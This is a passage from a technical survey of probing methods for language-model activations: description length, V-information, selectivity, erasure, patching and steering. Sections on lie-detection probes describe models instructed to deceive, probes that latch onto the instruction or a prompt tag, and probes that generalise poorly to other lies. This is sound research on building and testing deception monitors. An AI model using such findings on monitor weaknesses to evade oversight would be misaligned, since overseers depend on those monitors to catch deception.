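An operator trains a monitor once and may then run it on millions of requests. If labelled examples are plentiful, the operator has little reason to care that Probe B needed more of them, because it ends up as good as Probe A. But with only 200 examples, Probe A leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty per label, compared with 0.7 for Probe B. Developers can write or generate many requests for help with cyberattacks, but they have few confirmed cases of a model deceiving someone without being told to.

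In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much labelled data a lie detector needs. They used transcripts in which four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true. Some transcripts included instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had these instructions and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise answered correctly. They varied the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 and the size of the probe from 1,200 to 30,000 parameters. They also varied the probe's access, from the text alone, to the probabilities of the words in the reply, to the model's hidden layers.

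On average, a probe with 100 labelled transcripts and access to one hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.92, while a probe without access to hidden layers reached only 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. For an auditor who needs an AUROC of 0.90, access to a single layer therefore reduced the number of labelled transcripts needed at least thirtyfold. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC rose to 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the AUROC with 3,000 transcripts, so probe size was not the main constraint. For the Mistral model, however, more transcripts could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

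These lies were easy to label because the researchers had instructed the models to tell them. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other types of lie, such as a model's claim not to know an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the maximum number of transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original type to 0.67 on the new ones. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more data made the results on new types slightly worse on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. Learning to detect instructed lies may therefore take much less effort than learning to detect other lies.

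The online code can measure whether easily collected examples help with scarce ones. Alice and Bob can start with a probe already trained on instructed lies, which are easy to collect, and use it to send the labels of the scarce cases. If this takes fewer bits than starting with an untrained probe, the instructed lies have saved some effort, whereas a higher total means they have made the probe's predictions on the scarce cases worse.

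We also learn little about a rare group of examples from a total over all of them. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of examples lowers the average loss by only πΔ. If one kind of lie makes up 1% of a dataset and a probe learns to save 1 bit on each case, the average improves by 0.01 bits. A developer could easily overlook that improvement, or choose a layer that has a shorter total code but no information about this kind of lie. The rare cases therefore need a separate description length.

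### What the length depends on

A description length depends on the probe design and training procedure used to measure it. Donoway and colleagues call this "not a defect but a feature", because training procedures differ in how efficiently they learn from data. That is a good answer for an operator who will train the monitor with the same procedure, but a less satisfactory one for comparing two layers, because the probe design may suit one layer better than the other.

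In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) choose a probe separately for each set of activations. They pick the design and regularisation strength with the highest Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior on the weights. This also selects the shortest code, since −log₂ of the evidence is the ideal description length under that prior. In tests on 28 tasks, random vectors never did better than trained ones, and the best design varied with the task and the activations. Searching through designs adds little to the description length, since specifying which of 16 designs was chosen takes only 4 more bits.

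The variational code also depends on the prior over the weights, a choice that *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls "seemingly arbitrary". The paper proves that transformers have variational codes that are optimal in the limit, but this guarantee may not help with a few hundred labels. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments on images, the variational code for the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits took 22.2 kilobits, compared with 4.1 for the online code. Several Gaussian priors gave similar results, so the prior was probably not the main difficulty. A long variational code may therefore reflect a poor search for β rather than anything about the activations. The online code needs no explicit prior, although regularisation during training can play the same role.

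With the online code, the result depends on the block schedule instead. If Alice sent the first 400 labels of the worked example as a single block, both probes would need 400 + 60 = 460 bits, and the code lengths would no longer show a difference in effort. Voita and Titov avoid this by starting with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the amount sent each time. But a large probe trained on a tiny block may do worse than guessing, and the extra bits from those early mistakes stay in the total. One of Blier and Ollivier's image networks beat guessing on new labels after 1,000 examples, but its total code didn't become shorter than the code without a network until 5,000. They reduce this problem by letting Alice and Bob switch between models as the data grow. The total also depends on the order of the examples, so there is reason to average over several random orders.

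Dataset size is harder to deal with because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a Probe C uses 0.3 bits per label from the second block onwards and never improves. Its total for 1,000 labels is 370 bits, less than Probe B's 390, although Probe B's final loss is a third of Probe C's. After 10,000 labels, Probe B's total is 1,290 bits and Probe C's is 3,070. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports such a reversal in ELMo. The input layer's code was 12% shorter than the first contextual layer's with 461 labelled words, but the contextual layer's code was 43% shorter with 474,838.

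Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the quality of the probe instead of the size of the dataset. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, the highest loss that counts as solving the task. If *L*(*i*) is the expected loss after training on *i* examples, the surplus description length is

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i}\max\big(0,\,L(i)-\varepsilon\big),$$

and the sample complexity is the smallest number of examples for which the loss is at most ε. With a tolerance of 0.2 bits, the surplus is 100 bits for Probe A and 250 for Probe B, and they need 200 and 400 labels on this schedule. Probe C never reaches the tolerance, so its surplus grows for as long as Alice keeps sending labels. When the data run out before a probe reaches the tolerance, a researcher can report only a lower bound, which is better than a ranking of probes that all fail.

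The tolerance has to be higher than the lowest loss the probe can approach. Pimentel and Cotterell point out that if one subtracts only the true entropy of the labels, the surplus of an agent with continuous weights grows without limit, because the agent can always learn its weights a little more precisely. An operator can set the tolerance at the highest loss acceptable in service. The sample complexity then estimates how many labelled cases the operator has to collect.

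## How the measures rank the same two layers

V-information, selectivity and description length can rank the same activations differently. Researchers have tried all three on part-of-speech information in ELMo, which gives each word a context-free vector and then passes the vectors through two contextual layers:

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Layer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy (higher is better) | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
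| Selectivity (higher is better) | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
| Variational code (shorter is better) | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | First |
| V-information above the word vectors (higher is better) | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | First |
| Conditional V-information given the word vectors (higher is better) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | First |

The first two rows come from Hewitt and Liang, the third from Voita and Titov, and the last two from Hewitt and colleagues. Only selectivity ranks the second layer higher.

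The accuracies differ by only about 240 of the 40,117 words in the held-out data. When Voita and Titov trained their own probe with different random seeds, one seed gave 97.48% for the first layer and 97.31% for the second, and another gave 97.38% and 97.48%. The code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds.

### Why the second layer is more selective

These selectivities imply that the linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. From the first layer to the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and 6.0 points on random tags. The second layer's selectivity is therefore 5.4 points higher only because the control task is harder from that layer.

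Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors. Being able to identify the word helps with real tags too, but much more with random ones.

The V-information results support this explanation. If *B* stands for the word vectors and *R* for a layer's activations, conditional V-information exceeds the plain difference by

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) - \big[I_V(R \to Y) - I_V(B \to Y)\big] = H_V(Y \mid R) - H_V(Y \mid B,R) = I_V(B \to Y \mid R).$$

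The word vectors would add 0.02 bits for a probe that already has the first layer and 0.04 bits for one that already has the second. These figures are small enough for rounding to matter, but the gap is wider for grammatical relations, at 0.01 and 0.06 bits. In both cases, a linear probe on the second layer misses more of what the word vectors provide.

A layer can therefore become more selective by making words harder to identify, without adding any grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang do not conclude that the second layer represents parts of speech better. They use selectivity to address a different concern, that the second layer barely improves on an untrained network. A probe on the untrained network scored 96.3% on real tags, 0.3 points below the second layer, and 75.7% on the control task, 10.5 points above it. The probe on the second layer does as well on real tags with much less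 access to word identity, so it probably relies on something the network learned in training. This is good evidence that the second layer carries grammatical information, but not that it carries more than the first.

Selectivity can also rank the first layer higher. When a bilinear probe predicted which word each word depends on, real accuracy fell by 5.2 points from the first layer to the second and control accuracy fell by only 4.7, so selectivity was slightly higher for the first layer (6.7) than for the second (6.2).

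### The same baseline for description length

For the random tags, Voita and Titov's variational code took 470 kilobits with the first layer and 612 with the second. Subtracting the code for the real tags gives

$$470 - 85 = 385 \quad\text{and}\quad 612 - 103 = 509.$$

By this difference, description length puts the second layer ahead too. The online code gives the same order, with differences of 419 and 602 kilobits, and so does each of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried. They instead compared the codes for the real tags directly and named the first layer the best.

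An untrained network is another possible baseline. On a larger corpus, the variational code took 209 kilobits with the first layer and 252 with the second, compared with 273 for either layer of a network with random weights. The first trained layer therefore saved 64 kilobits and the second saved 21, so the first layer ranks higher again.

| Baseline | Layer ahead by accuracy | Layer ahead by variational code |
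|---|---|---|
| None | First (97.2% against 96.6%) | First (85 kilobits against 103) |
| Random tags | Second (31.4 points against 26.0) | Second (509 kilobits against 385) |
| Untrained network | First (0.9 points against 0.3) | First (64 kilobits against 21) |

Accuracy and description length rank the two layers the same way in every row. In this case, the ranking changes only with the baseline.

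Subtracting the untrained network's score can't change the order of the two layers, because it takes the same number from both. The same is true when Hewitt and colleagues subtract the V-information of the word vectors from that of each layer. Subtracting the score on random tags can change the order, because each layer has its own control score. Conditional probing could also change the order, though it does not for ELMo.

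A control score that hardly varies has little effect on comparisons. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows probes through the training of two Pythia language models and finds that control scores change very little. In its comparison of timing, using plain probe scores instead of selectivity changed the counts by only one task out of twelve in each model.

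The choice of measure can still affect which layer scores highest when there is no baseline to subtract. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the AUROC for detecting failures peaked at layer 23, on a broad plateau. V-information peaked at layer 28 in a 4-billion-parameter model and at layer 18 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) treats the baseline as a "declared information set" that the scientific question determines. That rule also makes sense for ELMo. If the goal is only to tag words, no baseline is needed and the first layer is the better choice. The first layer is also slightly better if the goal is to learn what context adds to the word itself. A researcher worried that the probe has only learned a word list has a reason to prefer the second layer.

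### Limits of the comparison

Only the order of the layers within each row of the first table is informative, because numbers in different rows come from different setups and are not comparable. Hewitt and Liang used a linear probe on the Penn Treebank corpus with 45 tags. Voita and Titov used the same corpus and tags, but their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on a different corpus, OntoNotes, with 17 coarser tags. When they switched to finer tags, the first layer stayed ahead, but its lead in conditional V-information shrank to 0.01 bits. The comparison of description lengths with an untrained network also used OntoNotes, along with a version of ELMo trained on different text.

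ELMo is also an old model, included here because researchers tested all of these measures on it. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes on newer models to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and used random labels for each word form as the control. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell from 98.2% a quarter of the way through the model to 95.3% at the last layer, while selectivity rose from 34.7 to 48.4 points. Both changes occurred between these depths in 17 of the 20 models in their English results. In Llama-3-8B, one of the exceptions, control accuracy rose slightly, from 45.5% to 46.5%, so selectivity fell along with accuracy.

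### What each measure holds fixed

Whitney and colleagues compare measures by plotting a probe's loss on new data against the number of labelled training examples. Validation loss is the height of this curve at one dataset size, and mutual information corresponds to its limit for an unrestricted probe with unlimited data. Description length is the area under the curve up to the chosen dataset size, and surplus description length counts only the part of that area above a chosen loss tolerance.

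After training on 474,838 words, the loss was 0.08 with ELMo's first layer and 0.09 with its second. But reaching a tolerance of 0.1 took about 238,000 labelled words with the first layer and about 475,000 with the second.

| Measure | What the researcher fixes | What the result ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probe family and dataset size | The probe's confidence and how quickly it learned |
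| Mutual information | Nothing about the reader | The data and computation that extraction takes |
| V-information | Probe family | The number of examples needed to find a good reader |
| Selectivity | Probe family, dataset size and control labels | Shortcuts that the control labels don't follow |
| Conditional V-information | Probe family and baseline input | The effort of learning, and anything the baseline already provides |
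| Description length | Probe design, training procedure and dataset size | Whether a short code comes from the intended property or a shortcut |
| Surplus description length and sample complexity | Training procedure and tolerance | Any improvement beyond the tolerance |

Whitney and colleagues accept that the older measures suit some situations. Accuracy may be enough if the available dataset will never grow, and mutual information may be appropriate if labelled data are free and unlimited.

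### Three sets of activations for a deception label

These choices could affect a safety monitor, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the conversations in a set contain a lie, and a tag appears in the prompt for 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest answers. Three networks process the conversations. In the first, one direction in the activations separates lies from honest answers. In the second, the activations encode two features whose product is the label, as in the earlier example of truth and affirmation, and neither feature predicts the label alone. In the third, the activations encode only whether the tag is present.

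| Measure | Direct signal | Product of two features | Prompt tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | Perfect | Chance | High |
| V-information for linear probes | Complete | None | About half |
| Selectivity, with a random label for each question | High | Zero | High |
| Description length with a linear probe | Short | No saving | Intermediate |
| Conditional V-information given the tag, linear probes | Positive | None | None |
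| Conditional V-information given the tag, probes that can use products | Positive | Positive | None |

In all of the first four rows, the tag ranks above the product, although only the product determines whether the model is lying. Random labels for each question don't correct this, because a probe that detects the tag can't predict those labels, so its selectivity stays high. Adding the tag as a baseline removes its advantage, but linear probes still find nothing in the product. The ranking is right only when the developers choose both a suitable baseline and a suitable probe family.

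A control task can also expose the tag if its labels stay correlated with the tag. Developers could shuffle the deception labels among conversations with the same tag status, just as Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels within each position. A probe on the tag activations would score 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, for a selectivity of zero. A probe on the direct signal would score 100% on the real labels and 82% on the shuffled ones.

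These checks work only because the tag is sometimes wrong. If it accompanied every lie and no honest answer, the direct signal and the tag would match in every conversation, and no measure computed from those conversations could distinguish them. They would differ only in other data, such as conversations where a model lies without the tag. None of the measures predicts how a probe will perform on data unlike the conversations they were computed from.

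The measures also don't show whether the model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines probes from an earlier study of models instructed to answer truthfully or deceptively. The accuracy of those probes peaked around layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. Any of the measures could rank these layers, but each needs only the activations, the labels and perhaps a baseline, so deleting every later layer of the model would not change the results.

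## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by erasing it from the activations, replacing the activations with those from another input, or switching off individual features that carry the information, and then checking whether the output changes. Each method can change too little or too much, so the controls are as important as the intervention.

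### Erasing what a probe reads

The simplest erasure removes one direction. If *u* is a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

sets the component of *h* along *u* to zero and leaves every other direction unchanged. The original probe now gives all inputs the same score, but a new probe may find the same property along another direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeat the step. They train a linear classifier, remove its directions, train another on what is left, and stop when a new classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always naming the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

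They applied it to BERT's final activations, from which the model predicts words. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly because they were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
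| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find where phrases start and end, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may still use it in layers before the erasure, which the test does not cover. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasure hurt performance.

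The last column is a control. Removing any directions can hurt a model, so the researchers also removed the same number of random ones. For grammatical relations, the comparison can show little, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors already destroys most of its ability to name words.

Another control tests whether the erasure removed anything besides the property. Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each erased vector and retrained the output layer. With coarse parts of speech, word accuracy returned to 97.3%, so the missing label was enough to explain the damage. With grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, which suggests the erasure also removed other information.

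Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with more precise erasure methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average of all other examples to the average of the examples with that label. LEACE comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the label. Both removed at most 45 directions, while INLP removed up to 779. Each cell gives word accuracy after erasure, then after removing as many random directions:

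| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | Part of speech, fine (%) | Part of speech, coarse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

INLP failed the control in two of the three cases, because random removal did more damage than targeted removal. The other two methods passed every time. All three methods reduced linear probes to roughly the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but they give very different estimates of how much BERT relies on grammatical relations. Word accuracy fell by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The evidence that BERT uses these properties is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how much it uses them.

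### When erasure removes the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on the wrong features even when the right ones would give it perfect accuracy. As an invented example, suppose a model's activations contain two numbers, *a* and *b*. The number *a* is positive in tests and negative in real use, and *b* is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. The model ignores *a* and refuses whenever *b* is positive.

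| Case | *a* | *b* | *a* after erasure | *b* after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real use, harmless | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, harmless | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Real use, harmful | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

An auditor trains a probe to tell tests from real use. A probe that uses only *a* gets all four cases right, and the closest case is 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights *a* and *b* equally also gets them all right, but its closest case is 1.41 away. Training methods that maximize the margin produce the second probe, and logistic regression on separable data tends towards it if it runs long enough.

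The last two columns show the result of erasing that probe's direction. In two of the four cases *b* is now zero, so the model has to guess whether to refuse, and its expected accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model's refusals depend on whether it is being tested. The erasure is also incomplete, because *a* still separates tests from real use in the other two cases.

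Mean projection would have worked here because harmful requests are equally common in tests and real use, so the averages for the two differ only in *a*. If most of the tests had involved harmful requests, the direction between the averages would have been tilted as well.

Kumar and colleagues tested for this problem with classifiers that could not be using the erased concept, because the concept had the same value throughout their training data. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing the concept with INLP should not have affected the classifier, but its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. Kumar and colleagues recommend this test as a standard check. If an erasure method damages a model known not to use a concept,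 then damage to another model is not evidence that the other model uses it.

Researchers can also measure directly how complete and how precise an intervention was. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, do this with "validation probes", which are trained on different sentences from those used to design the intervention. Their test sentences resemble "the boy with the keys ... the door", where BERT has to supply a verb that should agree with "boy" rather than "keys". In the data for the validation probes, whether one noun is singular or plural is independent of whether the other is, so a probe for one gains nothing by detecting the other.

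Completeness, *C*, measures how close the validation probe's output comes to the intended result. After a removal, the probe should give singular and plural equal probability. After a switch to plural, it should be certain of plural. Selectivity, *S*, here means how little the intervention changes the output of the probe for the other noun, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's use of the word. Reliability combines them:

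$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness and reliability are near zero. Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity in every method they tried, and no method was reliable in all layers. Methods that switched a property to another value were more reliable than methods that removed it, and more reliable interventions had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. Like any probe, a validation probe can miss information that a later layer extracts.

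### Patching activations from another input

Activation patching takes the replacement values from a real run of the model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A second, "donor" sentence repeats Mary's name, so the answer is "John". The researchers run the model on both sentences and save the outputs of a few attention heads from the donor run. They then rerun the original sentence, replacing those heads' outputs with the saved ones. If the model now prefers "John", those heads carry the information that determines the answer.

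In GPT-2 small, three heads were enough to transfer the answer more than 90% of the time. In five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, two heads were enough. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate on the task, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference.

Patching moves everything that differs between the two runs, so the inputs should differ only in the property of interest. Patching in activations from an input with the same value of the property but different wording should not change the answer, and neither should patching an equal number of unrelated heads. The output also has to remain a sensible answer, because mixing two runs can put the model in a state that no real input produces. Even a clean result applies to a location in the network, so to test a probe's direction, researchers have to patch only the component of the activations along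 that direction.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, combined erasure, patching and a third intervention in a setting where the correct algorithm is known. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. Three quantities could be recovered from the models:

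- the depth, or number of brackets currently open;
- the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting;
- the position of the most recent unclosed bracket.

Probes on the residual stream recovered depth and distance, and attention in the second layer went almost entirely to the unclosed bracket. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, but erasing its directions did not reduce accuracy. Erasing a two-dimensional subspace for distance also had almost no effect, although erasing a random subspace of the same size did substantial damage. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection. Patching in clean activations before the second attention module repaired none of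 the corrupted runs, but patching them in after it repaired all of them, so the model retrieves the answer in that module.

The researchers erased two quantities from the residual stream but blocked the third in the attention pattern, so the comparison is not quite equal. They also found that the directions for depth and distance help determine where the second layer attends, so these quantities may play some part in the computation, even though the models can answer without them at the point of erasure. The main result largely held when Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture to match verbs with subjects in template sentences. Blocking the one connection between verb and subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

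### Ablating individual features

A probe's direction usually mixes many signals, and the model may use only some of them. *Decodability is Not Causality* separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. If feature *i* has direction *d*ᵢ and strength *f*ᵢ, the score of a linear probe with weights *w* is approximately

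$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

leaving out the constant. To ablate a set of features, the researchers subtract *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ for each feature in the set and let the model continue.

The probe detects truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers ranked 16,384 features by how closely they align with the probe, |*w*·*d*ᵢ|. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

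Ablating 16 features from the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's score more than the shared ones did, by a relative 0.24 compared with 0.05. An operator who watched only the probe would have mistaken the less effective intervention for the stronger one.

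Every answer was still "True" or "False" after the ablations, so the flips were not garbled output. But that check can't detect a bias towards one of the two words. Of 90 flips in one test on 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more truthful. The features influence which word the model outputs, but this is not evidence that they encode whether a statement is true.

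The shared features were also bound to have some advantage, because the researchers had selected them for their estimated effect on the answer. A fairer test used half of the statements to choose the features and the other half to measure flips. This narrowed the gap, with flip rates of 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Evidently, some of the probe-only features also affect the model's answers.

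### Correct information behind wrong answers

Wrong answers can also help separate what a probe can extract from what a model uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign one word to a first key and another word to a second key, with a long stretch of filler after each. The prompt then asks for the first word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time. When it named a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing among the candidates.

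The figure fell to 39% with 512 tokens of filler. In a harder task, where the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first, the corresponding figures were 35% and 12%. Chance is also a low baseline, because the first task assigns only two words, and a probe that could recover both without telling them apart would be right about half the time.

Karim and colleagues describe such failures by comparing the information in the final activations *H* about the correct value *V* with the information in the model's answer *Y*:

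$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}.$$

The ratio depends only on the model's answers, although a low value is meant to show that information is present but unused. The last token's activations preserve the whole prompt, which determines *V*, so the denominator is always the full entropy of *V*. The probe's success is the informative result, because it shows that a linear reader could have recovered the word.

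The researchers used patching to help locate the failure. Giving late attention layers activations from a successful run tended to restore the right word, while late MLPs tended to push the model towards the wrong one. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score on the first task from 0 to 399 out of 400, so it could report the word when the evidence was close by.

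Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied facts that a model learned in training rather than from the prompt. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then counted the pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which each scoring method gave the correct one a higher score. For example, Gemma 2 9B had to say which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating them ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

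Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe always beat the best of three scores based on the model's output. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, and they kept the tested facts out of the probe's training data. Two features of the design weaken the result as evidence about use. Only the probe was trained on labelled examples, so some of its advantage over the output-based scores may come from that training. The probe also reads activations from a run in which the candidate answer is already written out, and a model may be able to recognise "Volvo Buses" as correct without having that answer in its activations when it has to produce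 one.

### Steering along directions that a probe can't read

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected steering to fail wherever the answer could not be decoded, but found that it more often worked. The experiment used function vectors, each of which is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. Adding one can, for instance, make a model give a word's antonym without any examples in the prompt.

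Nadaf tested whether the answer was decodable by applying the model's output layer to the activations at every depth and checking whether the right word was among the ten most likely. This test and the steering test both had a pass mark of 10% accuracy. Out of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked without decoding in ten, and decoding worked without steering in three. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of the ten, so the output layer had been too weak a decoder in those cases. In the other five, none of the decoders recovered it.

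A function vector probably encodes an instruction such as "give the opposite", which later layers carry out. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32. When Nadaf passed the vectors themselves through the output layer, the result was an incoherent list of words, even for vectors with over 90% steering accuracy. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model was using that direction before anyone added it.

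Conversely, a direction that reads a property well may be useless for changing behaviour. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. Linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the earliest stage. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the model's answers no more than adding random directions of the same length. It made the answers worse in four of the other five combinations and better in one. Chance would put about two of the 48 outside the range that Xun counted as no effect, so the single improvement is weak evidence that adding the direction helps. The test covers only one direction added at one place, so another intervention might have worked.

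A 2026 proposal on an AI safety forum argues that detecting a property, steering it and silencing it by erasing a direction may require different directions. The author compared two common ways to find a direction, the difference between class averages and logistic regression. In Gemma 2, erasing the difference-of-averages direction for refusal made the model refuse 3 percentage points more often, while erasing the logistic regression direction reduced refusals. For sycophancy in Llama 3, only the difference between averages worked.

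The suggested explanation resembles Kumar and colleagues' argument. If refused prompts also tend to be longer or more formal, the difference between averages partly reflects length or formality, and erasing it may leave the real signal mostly intact. The author therefore removes the largest direction of variation within each class and recomputes the difference. In Gemma 2, erasing this corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points. The proposed routine uses the plain direction if its cosine similarity with the corrected one is at least 0.8, and the corrected one otherwise. It then erases the chosen direction at every token and raises an alarm unless the behaviour changes in the expected way by a statistically clear margin.

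This method found all 17 directions that could silence a behaviour in 22 tests, but the author chose the cutoff of 0.8 on the same data. Silencing is a useful addition to steering, because steering hard enough can change behaviour even along a direction the model normally ignores. Silencing can still miss a direction the model uses if later layers rebuild the erased signal, and it can make an unused direction look used if the erasure damages something else.

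### Registering a causal claim and certifying it

All these experiments estimate an effect from a limited number of prompts, often after a search through many candidate heads or directions. The candidate that scores best on a batch tends to look better than it is. He and colleagues found that the usual practice of reading the result off the batch led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts per candidate, and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

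Their alternative is to write down the claim before the decisive test and collect evidence until it is strong enough. Suppose the claim is that patching a certain set of heads transfers the answer with probability above τ, and the true success rate is μ. To limit the chance of certifying a false claim to α, a test that is sure to certify the true one needs on average at least

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

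interventions. The denominator is the information that one intervention provides, on average, against the nearest version of the facts in which the claim is false. With α at 5% and τ at 0.9, the minimum depends heavily on how far the true rate is above the threshold:

| True success rate | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 179 |
| 0.91 | about 5,200 |

The researchers first search for promising sets of heads and estimate their success rates in a pilot. They then register the claim, the candidate sets and a predicted range for the number of interventions before starting the live test, which uses a newly drawn pair of prompts for each intervention. After each result they update a measure of the evidence for the claim, and they certify the claim once the measure reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% error rate. The guarantee holds whenever they stop, so they can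 check the evidence as often as they like.

They audited 223 such claims in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the claims, the number of interventions fell within the registered range, which was meant to cover 80% of cases. Every certified set exceeded its threshold on a fresh sample.

The wording of a claim affects how much testing it needs. Showing that some set of at most three heads is enough takes only one successful set, but showing that no pair of heads is enough requires evidence against every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model.

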